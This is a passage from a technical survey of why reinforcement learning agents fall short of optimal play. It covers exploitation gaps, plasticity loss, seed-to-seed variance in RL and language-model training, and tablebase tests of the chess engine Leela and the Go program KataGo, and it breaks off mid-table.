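An agent can produce good episodes throughout training and still end up with a policy that rarely repeats them. Better exploration would help such an agent little, because it already has the experience it needs but fails to learn from it. Berseth's comparison with the agent's own best episodes measures this failure. Luck may inflate the measurement, but other experiments show that the failure is real.

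### Berseth's two-part gap

Let B be the return of the best experience that the agent generated during training. The suboptimality gap then splits into two parts:

J(π*) − J(π) = [J(π*) − B] + [B − J(π)].

The left bracket is the exploration gap, the reward that the agent never found. The right bracket is the exploitation gap, the reward that it found but did not learn to collect reliably. Suppose the best possible cleaning run collects 100 grams, a robot vacuum's best run in training collected 90, and its final policy averages 40. The exploration gap is then 10 grams and the exploitation gap is 50.

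Berseth measures B in three ways:

- The single best episode. In a deterministic game, replaying its actions gives the same score again.
- The average of the best 5% of all episodes in training. This suits games with randomness better.
- The average of the best 5% of recent episodes. For DQN, these are still in the replay memory, so the network can train on them.

To combine results from several games, he divides each exploitation gap by the largest value it could have if training had achieved nothing:

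(B − J(π)) / (B − J(initial policy)).

The result is 0 if the policy matches its best experience and 1 if it is no better than before training.

Berseth trained DQN and PPO with four random seeds on Atari games, MinAtar (simplified Atari games), Craftax and several simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, an easy running task, the exploitation gap was close to zero. On harder tasks, the return of the best experience was typically two to three times that of the learned policy. The normalized gap was about 0.68 on five representative Atari games. On Montezuma's Revenge, the average return stayed near zero, although the agent regularly produced much better episodes.

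The gap was about as large for recent episodes as for all episodes, so the agents were failing to reproduce recent successes as well as old ones. Berseth notes in a summary of the work that in many of the tasks, the gap did not shrink with further training.

Two common ways of improving agents widened the exploitation gap. Adding RND's novelty bonus raised returns, but the best experience improved by more than the average. Replacing DQN's usual three-layer network with the deeper ResNet-18 also increased the gap on Atari. On HalfCheetah, Berseth tried six network depths between 4 and 256 layers, and the gap grew with depth.

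### How luck inflates the estimate

The best of many episodes beats the average even when the agent has nothing left to learn. Suppose an optimal policy plays a game of chance, and its returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. The best of 10,000 episodes lies about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean on average:

100 + 3.85 × 30 ≈ 215.

The estimated exploitation gap is therefore 115 points for a policy whose true gap is zero. Averaging the best 5% of episodes reduces the error but still gives about 162.

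The error is larger if a few episodes last much longer than the rest. In a game where the agent scores steadily and has the same small chance of dying at every moment, returns roughly follow an exponential distribution. The table compares the two cases for a policy that averages 100 points and started from 0:

| Distribution of returns | Measure of best experience | B | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|
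| Normal | Best of 10,000 | 215 | 0.54 |
| Normal | Average of best 5% | 162 | 0.38 |
| Exponential | Best of 10,000 | 979 | 0.90 |
| Exponential | Average of best 5% | 400 | 0.75 |

Luck alone can thus produce a larger gap than the 0.68 that Berseth measured on Atari.

Berseth acknowledged that the estimator may overestimate, and tested it on deterministic versions of MinAtar games, where a policy could certainly match the score of the best episode. The learned policies still scored lower, so the gap in these games is real.

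Part of the gap between DQN's policy and its best episodes came from random exploratory actions, which took the agent off good paths. When Berseth turned these actions off in MinAtar Breakout, the policy came close to the average of its best 5% of episodes. In MinAtar Space Invaders, the policy still fell far short of the single best episode without them.

The deterministic tests don't measure how much of the Atari figure is luck. A stricter test would be to freeze the final policy, run it for thousands of episodes and take the best 5%. If those were as good as the best 5% from late in training, ordinary variation between episodes could explain the whole difference.

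Novelty bonuses could also widen the gap without causing a learning problem. If the best experience rises from 200 to 400 points and the average from 100 to 200, the gap in points doubles even though the policy still scores half as much as its best experience. Training with a bonus also rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, which may discourage it from repeating its highest-scoring episodes. The HalfCheetah result is better evidence of a learning problem, because a shallow network had almost no gap on the same task.

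### Primacy bias

Training a new network on a poorly performing agent's data avoids the problem of lucky episodes. If the new network learns well, the data were good enough and something was wrong with the old network.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that learns Q-values from a replay memory and works with continuous actions such as motor forces. The agent performed poorly with a replay ratio of 9 network updates per step of experience, instead of the usual 1. The researchers then restarted the algorithm with new random weights but kept the failing agent's memory. The new agent's return rose quickly and approached the best achievable on the task. It also collected its own data, but it got a good start from old data that the first agent had been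 unable to use.

Nikishin and colleagues blamed overfitting to early experience, which they called primacy bias. The memory contains little at first, so a high replay ratio means many updates on the same few examples. The resulting policy then collects poor data, which makes recovery harder. In an extreme test, they let an agent collect 100 steps of experience, updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps, and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

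Another agent had to swing up and balance a pole, and it earned a reward only near the goal. It reached the goal in about 2% of its episodes but did not improve, so its data contained the reward and the network failed to learn from it.

Their remedy was to periodically reset some or all of the network's layers to random weights while keeping the replay memory. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps, often to a higher level than before. The next table gives average scores, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of runs. DrQ is an agent that learns robot control from images, and SPR is a relative of DQN designed to learn from little data.

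| Agent and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games (human = 1) | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots | 569 | 762 |

The uncertainty ranges for SAC overlap, but those for the other two agents do not. Resets made the most difference at high replay ratios and none on tasks the agent already learned well. Performance suffered badly when the researchers also emptied the replay memory at each reset.

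### Loss of plasticity

Later research shifted its focus from early overfitting to plasticity, a network's ability to learn new things. Q-learning demands unusual plasticity because a Q-network, unlike an image classifier, which usually trains on fixed labels, trains on targets that include its own changing estimates. It must therefore keep overwriting what it has learned.

In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) measured plasticity directly. Every 5,000 steps, they copied a DQN agent's network and trained the copy for 2,000 steps to reproduce randomly generated functions. Copies made later in the agent's training learned these functions more slowly.

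None of four simple candidate causes explained the loss of plasticity in 128 agents trained under different conditions: the size of the weights, the number of inactive neurons, and two measures of how varied the network's internal signals are. Each correlated only weakly with plasticity, and the correlation was positive in some tasks and negative in others. Wider networks lost less plasticity, but even the widest that fit on one graphics processor lost some.

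In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), PPO was used to train a simulated ant to walk. Training lasted 50 million steps in an unchanging environment. The average return rose for about 3 million steps, then collapsed because of the loss of plasticity. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. Lucky episodes can't explain the collapse, because the return was averaged over 30 runs. A policy saved after 3 million steps would have been far better than the final one.

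The same researchers found a similar decline without any reinforcement learning. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. It classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. The tasks had not become harder, so the network had become worse at learning.

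L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, largely prevented the collapse of the walking ant. So did continual backpropagation, which regularly gives a tiny fraction of little-used neurons new random weights. Continual backpropagation worked best with a slight L2 penalty.

### Dormant neurons

An inactive neuron is an obvious place to look for lost learning ability. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each neuron the score

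average activation of the neuron / average activation in its layer,

ignoring the sign of the activations. They called a neuron dormant if its score was at or below a small threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a neuron whose average activation is 0.1 in a layer that averages 2 has a score of 0.05 and counts as dormant.

The share of dormant neurons grew steadily as DQN trained on Atari. To find out why, Sokar and colleagues trained one image classifier on fixed labels and another on labels they occasionally shuffled. Dormant neurons became rarer in the first classifier but increased sharply at each shuffle in the second. They also increased when DQN learned from a fixed set of recorded games, but not when its targets were fixed too. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing data.

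Removing the dormant neurons did not hurt the agent's current performance, but a network with many of them had trouble learning something new. When Sokar and colleagues trained such a network to imitate a good DQN agent, it got worse as training continued, while a fresh network kept improving.

Their method, ReDo, periodically gives dormant neurons new incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output barely changes. On 17 Atari games at four times DQN's usual replay ratio, ReDo beat both periodic resets and a penalty on large weights. Making the network up to four times as wide helped much less and left the share of dormant neurons about the same. These agents trained for 10 million frames instead of the usual 200 million, so the result is mainly about how quickly an agent learns.

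ReDo's success doesn't prove that dormant neurons are the main cause of plasticity loss. Lyle and colleagues found that networks often lose plasticity even without dormant neurons. In their survey of about 50 remedies, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) also consider it unclear whether dormant neurons are a cause or a symptom.

### Which remedies have held up

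By the end of 2025, researchers still had not identified the precise cause of plasticity loss, according to *AltNet* (2025). They had a better idea of what helps, and Klein and colleagues conclude that general techniques from other areas of deep learning often do better than methods designed to preserve plasticity.

Layer normalization has the most consistent record in their survey. It rescales the signals within each layer to a standard mean and spread. According to *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024), one benefit is that an inactive neuron can recover, because it can still receive a learning signal through the other neurons in its layer. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization to a version of DQN, its scores improved across the 57 Atari games, although they could not be sure that better plasticity was the reason.

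Normalization does not always help. Dohare and colleagues found that it made plasticity loss worse, while L2 regularization helped. But *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) found clear gains from layer normalization and none from L2 for another relative of DQN on Atari. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that for algorithms such as PPO, layer normalization restored performance in training but not reliably on new test data.

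Resets remain useful, mainly for algorithms with a replay memory. PPO discards its data after each batch, so a complete reset could erase what it has learned. Klein and colleagues recommend a softer version for such algorithms:

new weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × random weights.

If α is too high, the network stays hard to train, and if it is too low, the agent loses its skills.

A related technique, plasticity injection, can show whether plasticity loss is limiting an agent's performance. It freezes the network's final layers, adds the output of a trainable copy with new random weights, and subtracts the output of a frozen duplicate of that copy. The two new outputs cancel at first, so the agent's behavior doesn't change. If its performance then improves substantially, the old layers were limiting it.

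In the latest test of resets and normalization, *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC on three simulated control tasks and added noise to the agent's observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with observation noise. But resets combined with layer normalization did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise, so developers can't assume that two methods that help separately will work well together.

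In the hardest noisy settings, learning failed mostly because the Q-value updates became unstable, and gradual plasticity loss was no longer the main problem. This instability can occur when errors in the network's estimates feed back into its own targets. Nikishin and colleagues had found that resets rescued some runs of this kind, in which the estimates had grown far too large and hundreds of thousands of further steps had not corrected them.

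## Differences between runs that vary only the random seed

In many of the experiments described so far, some runs of an algorithm succeeded and others failed, although only the random seed differed. The seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as the network's initial weights, the exploratory actions and the order in which the agent replays stored experience. It doesn't affect which policy is best, so if runs of the same algorithm on the same task end with different expected returns, only those with the highest return can be optimal.

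The spread between runs sets a minimum for the average gap, because the optimal policy does at least as well as the best run. Suppose five robot vacuum cleaners, trained in the same way with different seeds, collect 95, 93, 90, 60 and 12 grams of dust per cleaning. They average 70 grams, and the optimal policy collects at least 95, so the average gap is at least 25 grams. A small spread doesn't show that the gap is small, since five cleaners that all collect 12 grams may have missed the same dusty room.

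### How small differences grow

In *GzDRL* (2026), five PPO runs with the same seed on a simulated hovering task produced matching learning curves, while the curves from five runs with different seeds spread widely. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that an extremely small change to a neural network early in training makes otherwise identical runs diverge. This sensitivity fades quickly as training continues.

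A reinforcement learning policy influences the data it is trained on, which can widen the differences between seeds. Irpan (2018) suggests in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* that a policy improves much faster if it happens to find good examples early, but may learn nothing if it doesn't find any in time, because it becomes increasingly confident that whatever it tries will fail.

### Comparisons based on five runs

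Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed so much on a standard statistical test (p = 0.0016) that they could have been mistaken for results from different algorithms.

This shows that five runs can give a misleading result, but not how often they do. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and about six of those splits would show a difference at the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had already reported a similar result, and noted that some published code searched for the best seed. According to Henderson and colleagues, it was not uncommon for papers to average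 fewer than five runs or to report only the best few.

Keeping the best of several training runs is a sensible way to get one good policy, although reporting only the best runs gives a false picture of the algorithm. If 30% of runs fail, a developer who trains five and keeps the best has only a 0.2% chance (0.3^5) of ending up without a working policy. The deployed policy can therefore have a much smaller gap than the average run.

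### What a few runs can miss

A failure rate of 30% is realistic. Irpan trained an agent ten times to balance a pendulum, one of the simplest control tasks, and three of the runs failed. At that rate, the chance that five runs include no failure is

0.7^5 ≈ 0.17.

About one research team in six would see five successes in a row and might conclude that the method is reliable, even though that result is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 45%.

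Researchers usually express such uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the whole experiment many times, 95% of the intervals should contain the true average. For n runs with a standard deviation of s, the simplest version is

average ± t × s / √n,

where t is about 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three and 2.8 for five. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the interval extended about 90% of the average to either side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. Three runs per method were too few to rank the methods.

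The formula works poorly when runs either succeed or fail completely. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which, given five runs, repeatedly draws five at random from them, with repeats allowed, and records how much the average varies. But if none of the original runs failed, none of the redrawn samples contains a failure, and the interval is too optimistic. *Position* (2024) puts the minimum for trustworthy bootstrap intervals at 100 runs per algorithm and environment, which would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computing as usual. The number of runs needed depends on the task. In a DQN example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 to 30 runs were enough, while several intervals based on ten runs missed the true average.

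Few research groups can do 100 runs. As a compromise, Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2021 that researchers report intervals and use the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* also discusses this approach. Agarwal and colleagues used these tools to find discrepancies in earlier comparisons on Atari, Procgen and simulated robots.

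The interquartile mean is steadier than the ordinary mean because a few extreme runs hardly affect it, but for the same reason it can hide failures. Suppose 70 of 100 runs score 800 points and 30 score 0. The mean is 560, but the interquartile mean is 720 because it leaves out 25 of the 30 failures. The standard deviation is 367, so the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean runs from 193 to 927 and includes none of the failed runs.

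In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) found this pattern in real data. About 30% of 100 PPO runs failed to learn to swing up a pendulum, and these runs fell outside the band of one standard deviation. The researchers therefore prefer to report the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs. The next table gives this spread for four algorithms on a set of simulated control tasks, measured over the last 100,000 steps of training. TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 plan ahead with a learned model of the environment. Scores are percentages of the maximum the reward design allows.

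| Algorithm | Training steps | Median run, 48 tasks | Spread, 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 30% | 33% |
| SAC | 1 million | 32% | 25% |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 49% | 11% |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 50% | 17% |

The spread is calculated only over the 21 tasks on which every algorithm made some progress, because an algorithm that always fails varies little between runs. Even TD-MPC, the most consistent of the four algorithms, made little progress on 17 of the 48 tasks. For comparison, the spread was at most 5% when Tanaka and Mahmood trained ordinary image classifiers.

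A large difference between algorithms is visible despite the variation between seeds. On five Atari games, Rainbow's 5th-percentile run averaged 49% of the maximum, compared with 28% for DQN's 95th-percentile run.

### Why some runs fail

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, looked for the cause of failed runs in DrQ-v2, an image-based robot controller. They trained it 40 times on each of five tasks with especially high variance. On a walking task, most runs learned well, but several never started learning.

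Bad initial weights and bad early experience do not explain the failed runs. When the researchers started pairs of runs with the same weights and the same first experience, and let all other random choices differ, the scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated. Giving the agent good image features at the outset also did not solve the problem.

The trouble arose in the last step of the policy network, which squeezes each raw output x into the range from −1 to 1 with the function tanh(x). The learning signal is proportional to the slope of this function,

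1 − tanh²(x),

which is 0.79 at x = 0.5 but only 0.0002 at x = 5. If the raw outputs grow too large, the agent always pushes with full force and gets almost no signal about how to change. All runs seemed to begin in this state, and most of them escaped.

Bjorck and colleagues rescaled the signals in the second-to-last layer to a fixed overall size, penalized large outputs and gave the image features some extra training. On the walking task, the average return rose from 769 to 964 and the standard deviation fell from 350 to 6. Because the modified agent averaged 964 and the maximum possible return is 1,000, the original agent's average gap was between 195 and 231 points, and the changes closed at least five-sixths of it. Across 21 tasks, a version with further changes for sparse rewards cut the average standard deviation to less than a third.

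Tanaka and Mahmood added similar normalization to PPO and SAC, which narrowed the spread across seeds for PPO but left it mostly unchanged for SAC.

### Seeds in language-model training

For language models, researchers need to distinguish between two kinds of seed. The training seed usually determines the order of the problems and which answers the model samples while it learns. The evaluation seed determines only which answers the finished model samples during a test.

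Even the evaluation seed can make a large difference on a small test. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models with 20 evaluation seeds each. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, scores varied by up to 15 points without any retraining. One model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If someone tested this model once before and once after an update that changed nothing, the score would rise by at least two problems (6.7 points) about 23% of the time.

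Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for tests of this size. When they retested models that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning, many of the reported gains disappeared. The Open-RS models showed no significant improvement over the small DeepSeek model, despite reported gains of 10% to 15%. Another model, DeepScaleR, kept a clear lead with a score of 37.0%. Gains were also more reliable for models that had not already learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. One of these improved from 51.7% to 73.5% on a 500-problem test.

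Repeated tests of one finished model cannot show what a second training run would have produced. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant, Cue-GRPO, that gives more credit to rare correct solutions. The table shows the share of AIME problems that each model solved within one or 256 attempts:

| Training seed | GRPO, 1 attempt | Cue-GRPO, 1 attempt | GRPO, 256 attempts | Cue-GRPO, 256 attempts |
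|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4% | 8.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| 42 | 7.6% | 8.6% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| 123 | 8.7% | 8.2% | 44.4% | 46.7% |

The main experiment, which used seed 42, showed a gain of one point for a single attempt, but the result was reversed with the other two seeds. The advantage at 256 attempts appeared with all three seeds.

A standard formula gives the number of runs per method needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level:

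n ≈ 15.7 × (σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, measured a σ of about 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs per method, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

Other projects have found much less variation. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model scored between 46.8% and 48.8% on machine-learning tasks, with a standard deviation of 1 point. By the formula, about four runs per method would be enough to detect a 2-point gain at that level of variation. The scores were consistent but far from optimal, since another training method reached 68.7% on the same tasks.

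Differences between seeds are partly due to test size. In *SD-Search* (2026), the standard deviation across five training seeds was between 2.2 and 2.8 points on a test with 125 questions, but at most 1 point on tests with more than 3,000. Averaging over many tests also reduces these differences. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports averages over 14 benchmarks for three training seeds per method. The new method's worst run scored 2.5 points higher than the older method's best, and the 95% confidence interval for the average gain was 1.64 to 4.65 points.

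Researchers do not always repeat training, because it is expensive. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) reports one training run per configuration, so its confidence intervals do not cover variation between runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote".

### Different behavior at similar scores

Runs with similar scores can behave very differently. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles. The model had first learned from examples to admit when it failed, but the reward in the main training depended only on solving the puzzle. At the end, the runs solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

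The suboptimality gap doesn't measure this difference, because two policies that solve equally many puzzles earn the same reward whether or not they admit their failures. A further experiment supports this explanation. When nothing in the prompt determined whether the model should use a harmless polite phrase, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. After the researchers trained the model to use the phrase only when the prompt contained a certain marker, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

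Feng and colleagues also kept the seed fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of data. This affects the results only through rounding errors, which depend on the order of the calculations. Across six such variants, the share of admitted failures ranged from 19% to 85%. Differences could also arise late in training. In the most extreme of eight tests, ten runs continued from the same half-trained model ended with shares between 11% and 88%.

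Some differences between runs appear only when the task changes. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained 512 agents to reach a white line in a maze, varying only the seed. In tests on mazes with two objects, one agent did worse than random play when both objects were lines in a single primary color. Policies can also differ internally while behaving identically. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), Gross, Betten and Spieker verified that several policies visited the same states and took the same actions, although they relied on different features of their input.

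Developers can reduce the variation in behavior without rewarding each desired behavior separately. Feng and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model on failed answers. This cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 19 to 9 points, but the model solved fewer puzzles. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation fell from 28 to 9 points, and the model solved slightly more puzzles than without the penalty. In smaller experiments, two other model families, Gemma and Phi, did not vary as much even without the penalty.

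## Chess and Go programs tested on solved endgames

The best chess and Go programs beat every human player, so comparing them with humans no longer shows how far they are from optimal play. They still make mistakes. Haque, Husna and colleagues note in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that when such programs play themselves, Black wins some games and White wins others, whereas perfect players would get the same result every time. To count the mistakes, researchers need positions with exact answers. In chess these are endings with only a few pieces left, and in Go they are late positions that split into separate local fights.

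### How a tablebase works

A program builds a chess tablebase by working backward from checkmate:

1. It lists every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces and marks a position as lost if the side to move is in checkmate.
2. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
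4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds nothing new to mark. The remaining positions are draws.

A capture or a pawn promotion leads to an ending with different pieces, so the program solves those endings first. Existing tablebases cover every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings, and a chess program can look up the right move in them during a game. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had a database of five-piece and some six-piece endings, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). The tests below measure how well programs play without tablebases.

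### Leela's errors with three to five pieces

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. They selected three- and four-piece endings, excluding those that are almost always drawn. In the four-piece endings, each side has a king and one other piece, and both sides can have winning positions. Leela chose one move in every position where the choice could affect the result. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that preserved a win counted as correct even if another move would have won faster.

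*On the Road to Perfection?* compares a strong network, the best of its series up to May 2021, with a weak one from the same series that had been updated only 60 times since random play. The next table gives the number of mistakes in the four-piece endings. Each step of search adds about one new position to the search tree. The figures for 1,600 steps come from the longer thesis version, Haque (2021).

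| Ending (plus kings) | Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 400 steps | Strong, no search | Strong, 400 steps | Strong, 1,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
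| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

Without search, the weak network made a mistake in 10% of these positions and the strong one in 0.23%. With 400 steps of search, the weak network made mistakes in 0.8%, which was still worse than the strong network without search. With 1,600 steps of search, the strong network made 89 mistakes in 20.6 million positions.

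Haque also tested a much harder ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen, on a random 1% sample of its positions. The table compares the strong network's error rates there with its averages for the smaller endings:

| Search steps | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces (one ending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.003% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0 | 0.001% | 0.052% |
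| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

Search also helped less in the larger ending. A 1,600-step search cut the error rate by a factor of more than 500 in the four-piece ending but only 67 in the five-piece ending.

Even small error rates add up over a game. In the winning positions of the five-piece ending, the raw policy made a mistake 1.1% of the time. If that rate applied to every move of a 30-move win, the program would fail to win about 29% of these games against a perfect opponent. With 1,600 steps, the error rate was 0.011%, and the program would fail to win about 0.3%.

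### Where the errors occur

Haque and Müller's group sorted the positions by decision depth. For a winning position, this is the number of moves to checkmate under best play, counting both sides' moves. For a drawn position, it is the largest such number that can follow a losing move. The raw policy made the most mistakes at depths with few positions, even when checkmate was close.

A likely explanation is that these positions were also rare in Leela's training games. Haque and colleagues did not test this explanation, because they counted positions in the tablebase rather than in the training data. Unusual positions may also be harder because, for example, a quick win exists only when the pieces are arranged in an exceptional way.

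In queen against rook, 400 steps of search removed every mistake at shallow depths, and the remaining mistakes had no clear relation to how common the positions were. In two other endings, some mistakes at shallow depths remained.

### When search replaces a correct move

Search usually corrects the raw policy's mistakes. In one queen-against-queen position, the network gave a drawing move a probability of 10.7% and the winning move 9.7%. But it evaluated the position after the winning move much more favorably, so a few steps of search found the win.

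Search can also go wrong for the same reason. As it runs longer, it depends less on the network's move probabilities and more on the network's evaluations. If the evaluations after the winning move are too low, the search abandons that move.

In one of Haque's examples, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7, and it is White's turn. Moving the pawn to d4 wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws. The raw policy correctly favors the pawn move, at 35.6% to 34.8% for the king move. But the network rates the position after the king move slightly higher, at 0.15 against 0.11 after the pawn move, on a scale where 1 is a win and 0 is a draw. Leela therefore plays the king move with 400, 800 or 1,600 steps of search.

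Seeing why the pawn move wins requires looking 15 moves ahead, counting both sides. Each pawn needs five moves to become a queen, and White's gets there first. White's new queen then gives check on d3, c3 and a1. At the last check, Black's king is on d1, between White's queen on a1 and Black's on g1. The king has to step aside, and White takes the queen. The network's evaluations stay close to a draw early in this line but exceed 0.99 by the last check. The search reaches these positions after about 2,200 steps, and Leela plays the pawn move from 2,700 steps on.

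Haque lists 19 four-piece positions in which the raw policy was right and all three amounts of search were wrong. These are fewer than one in a million of the positions tested, but they account for about a fifth of the 89 mistakes that remained at 1,600 steps. In a five-piece example, the search chose a winning move for the first 36 steps, then chose drawing moves until step 80,187.

### Leela and Stockfish

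Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared Leela with Stockfish, a leading chess program that relies on a different search method and a much smaller network. They set both to the same playing strength and first tested them without search. Their results for 17 endings give these overall error rates:

| Endings | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Three pieces | 0.01% | 0.13% |
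| Four pieces | 1.48% | 0.88% |
| Five pieces (1% samples) | 1.63% | 1.69% |

Leela's error rate doubled from four to five pieces in this test, compared with an eightfold increase in Haque's thesis. The five-piece endings here had a single black pawn against two stronger white pieces, so the increase seems to depend heavily on the choice of endings.

Some of the errors were basic. When White had a queen and a rook against a pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the winning positions that Stockfish misplayed, compared with 57.5% of the positions it played correctly. With 400 steps of search, both programs improved greatly on the four retested sets of positions, and Leela remained ahead.

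These results don't show which program is better at full strength. The researchers set both to a rating of 2,850 because that was the highest Stockfish's rating setting offered. According to Haque, Stockfish is programmed to sometimes choose weaker moves at lower skill levels, so the setting may have added mistakes. Leela's network also played worse than the strong network in the earlier study. With king and queen against king, Leela's network made 173 mistakes, while even Haque's weak network made 109 in a set of almost the same size.

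### Newer Leela networks

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer-based network that has since raised Leela's playing strength by more than 100 Elo points. A 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%. The tablebase results above therefore probably overstate the error rate of today's Leela.

Newer networks still make clear mistakes without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a Leela network solved 88.6% of 10,000 chess puzzles without search and 99.6% with 400 search steps.

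*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines why this network fails. In many of the puzzles it got wrong, its intermediate layers ranked the correct move first, but the final layers replaced it with another, usually quieter, move. The study collected 8,648 such positions, 87% of which required a sacrifice. When the researchers changed the network's internal signals to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of these positions.

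Leela's raw policy learns to match the choices of its own search, so the researchers ran that search on the failed puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the search steps went to the correct move, which shows that the training objective was not at fault. Training would have taught the network the right answer if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. The network seems to have learned a preference for safe play that works in ordinary games but fails in unusual positions. Puzzles are unusual by design, so the 11% failure rate is much higher than would be expected in ordinary play.

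### An exact solver for Go endgames

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. Chess gets simpler as pieces disappear, but a Go board fills up, so nobody can build a tablebase of positions with few stones. Exact solutions are still possible late in the game, when safe stones divide the board into separate areas. Husna (2024), in *Analyzing KataGo*, explains how a solver developed by Müller uses this structure:

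1. It identifies stones that the opponent cannot capture and territory that the opponent cannot invade.
2. It divides the rest of the board into independent local fights.
3. It works out all possible sequences of moves in each fight. These include several moves in a row by one player, since the opponent may respond elsewhere on the board.
4. It scores the final positions and works backward to calculate how much each available move improves its player's position.
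5. If one move is at least as good as all the others by this measure, it plays that move. If some moves are not directly comparable, it searches through the best candidates.

Splitting the board into separate fights saves the solver a lot of work. If there are seven fights with 20 possible local positions each, the whole board has 20^7, or 1.28 billion, combinations, but the solver only has to examine 7 × 20 = 140 local positions and then combine the results. It can solve problems that take more than 60 moves to play out.

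### KataGo against the solver

In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on 22 problems from a 1994 book on the mathematics of Go endgames. White moves first in each problem and can win by half a point, but most of the problems have only one or two winning moves. They also tested versions of the problems that the solver can handle because the boundaries between the fights are clearer, and positions from games the solver had played perfectly from such problems. KataGo measures search in visits, which are similar to Leela's steps.

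| Positions | Number | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
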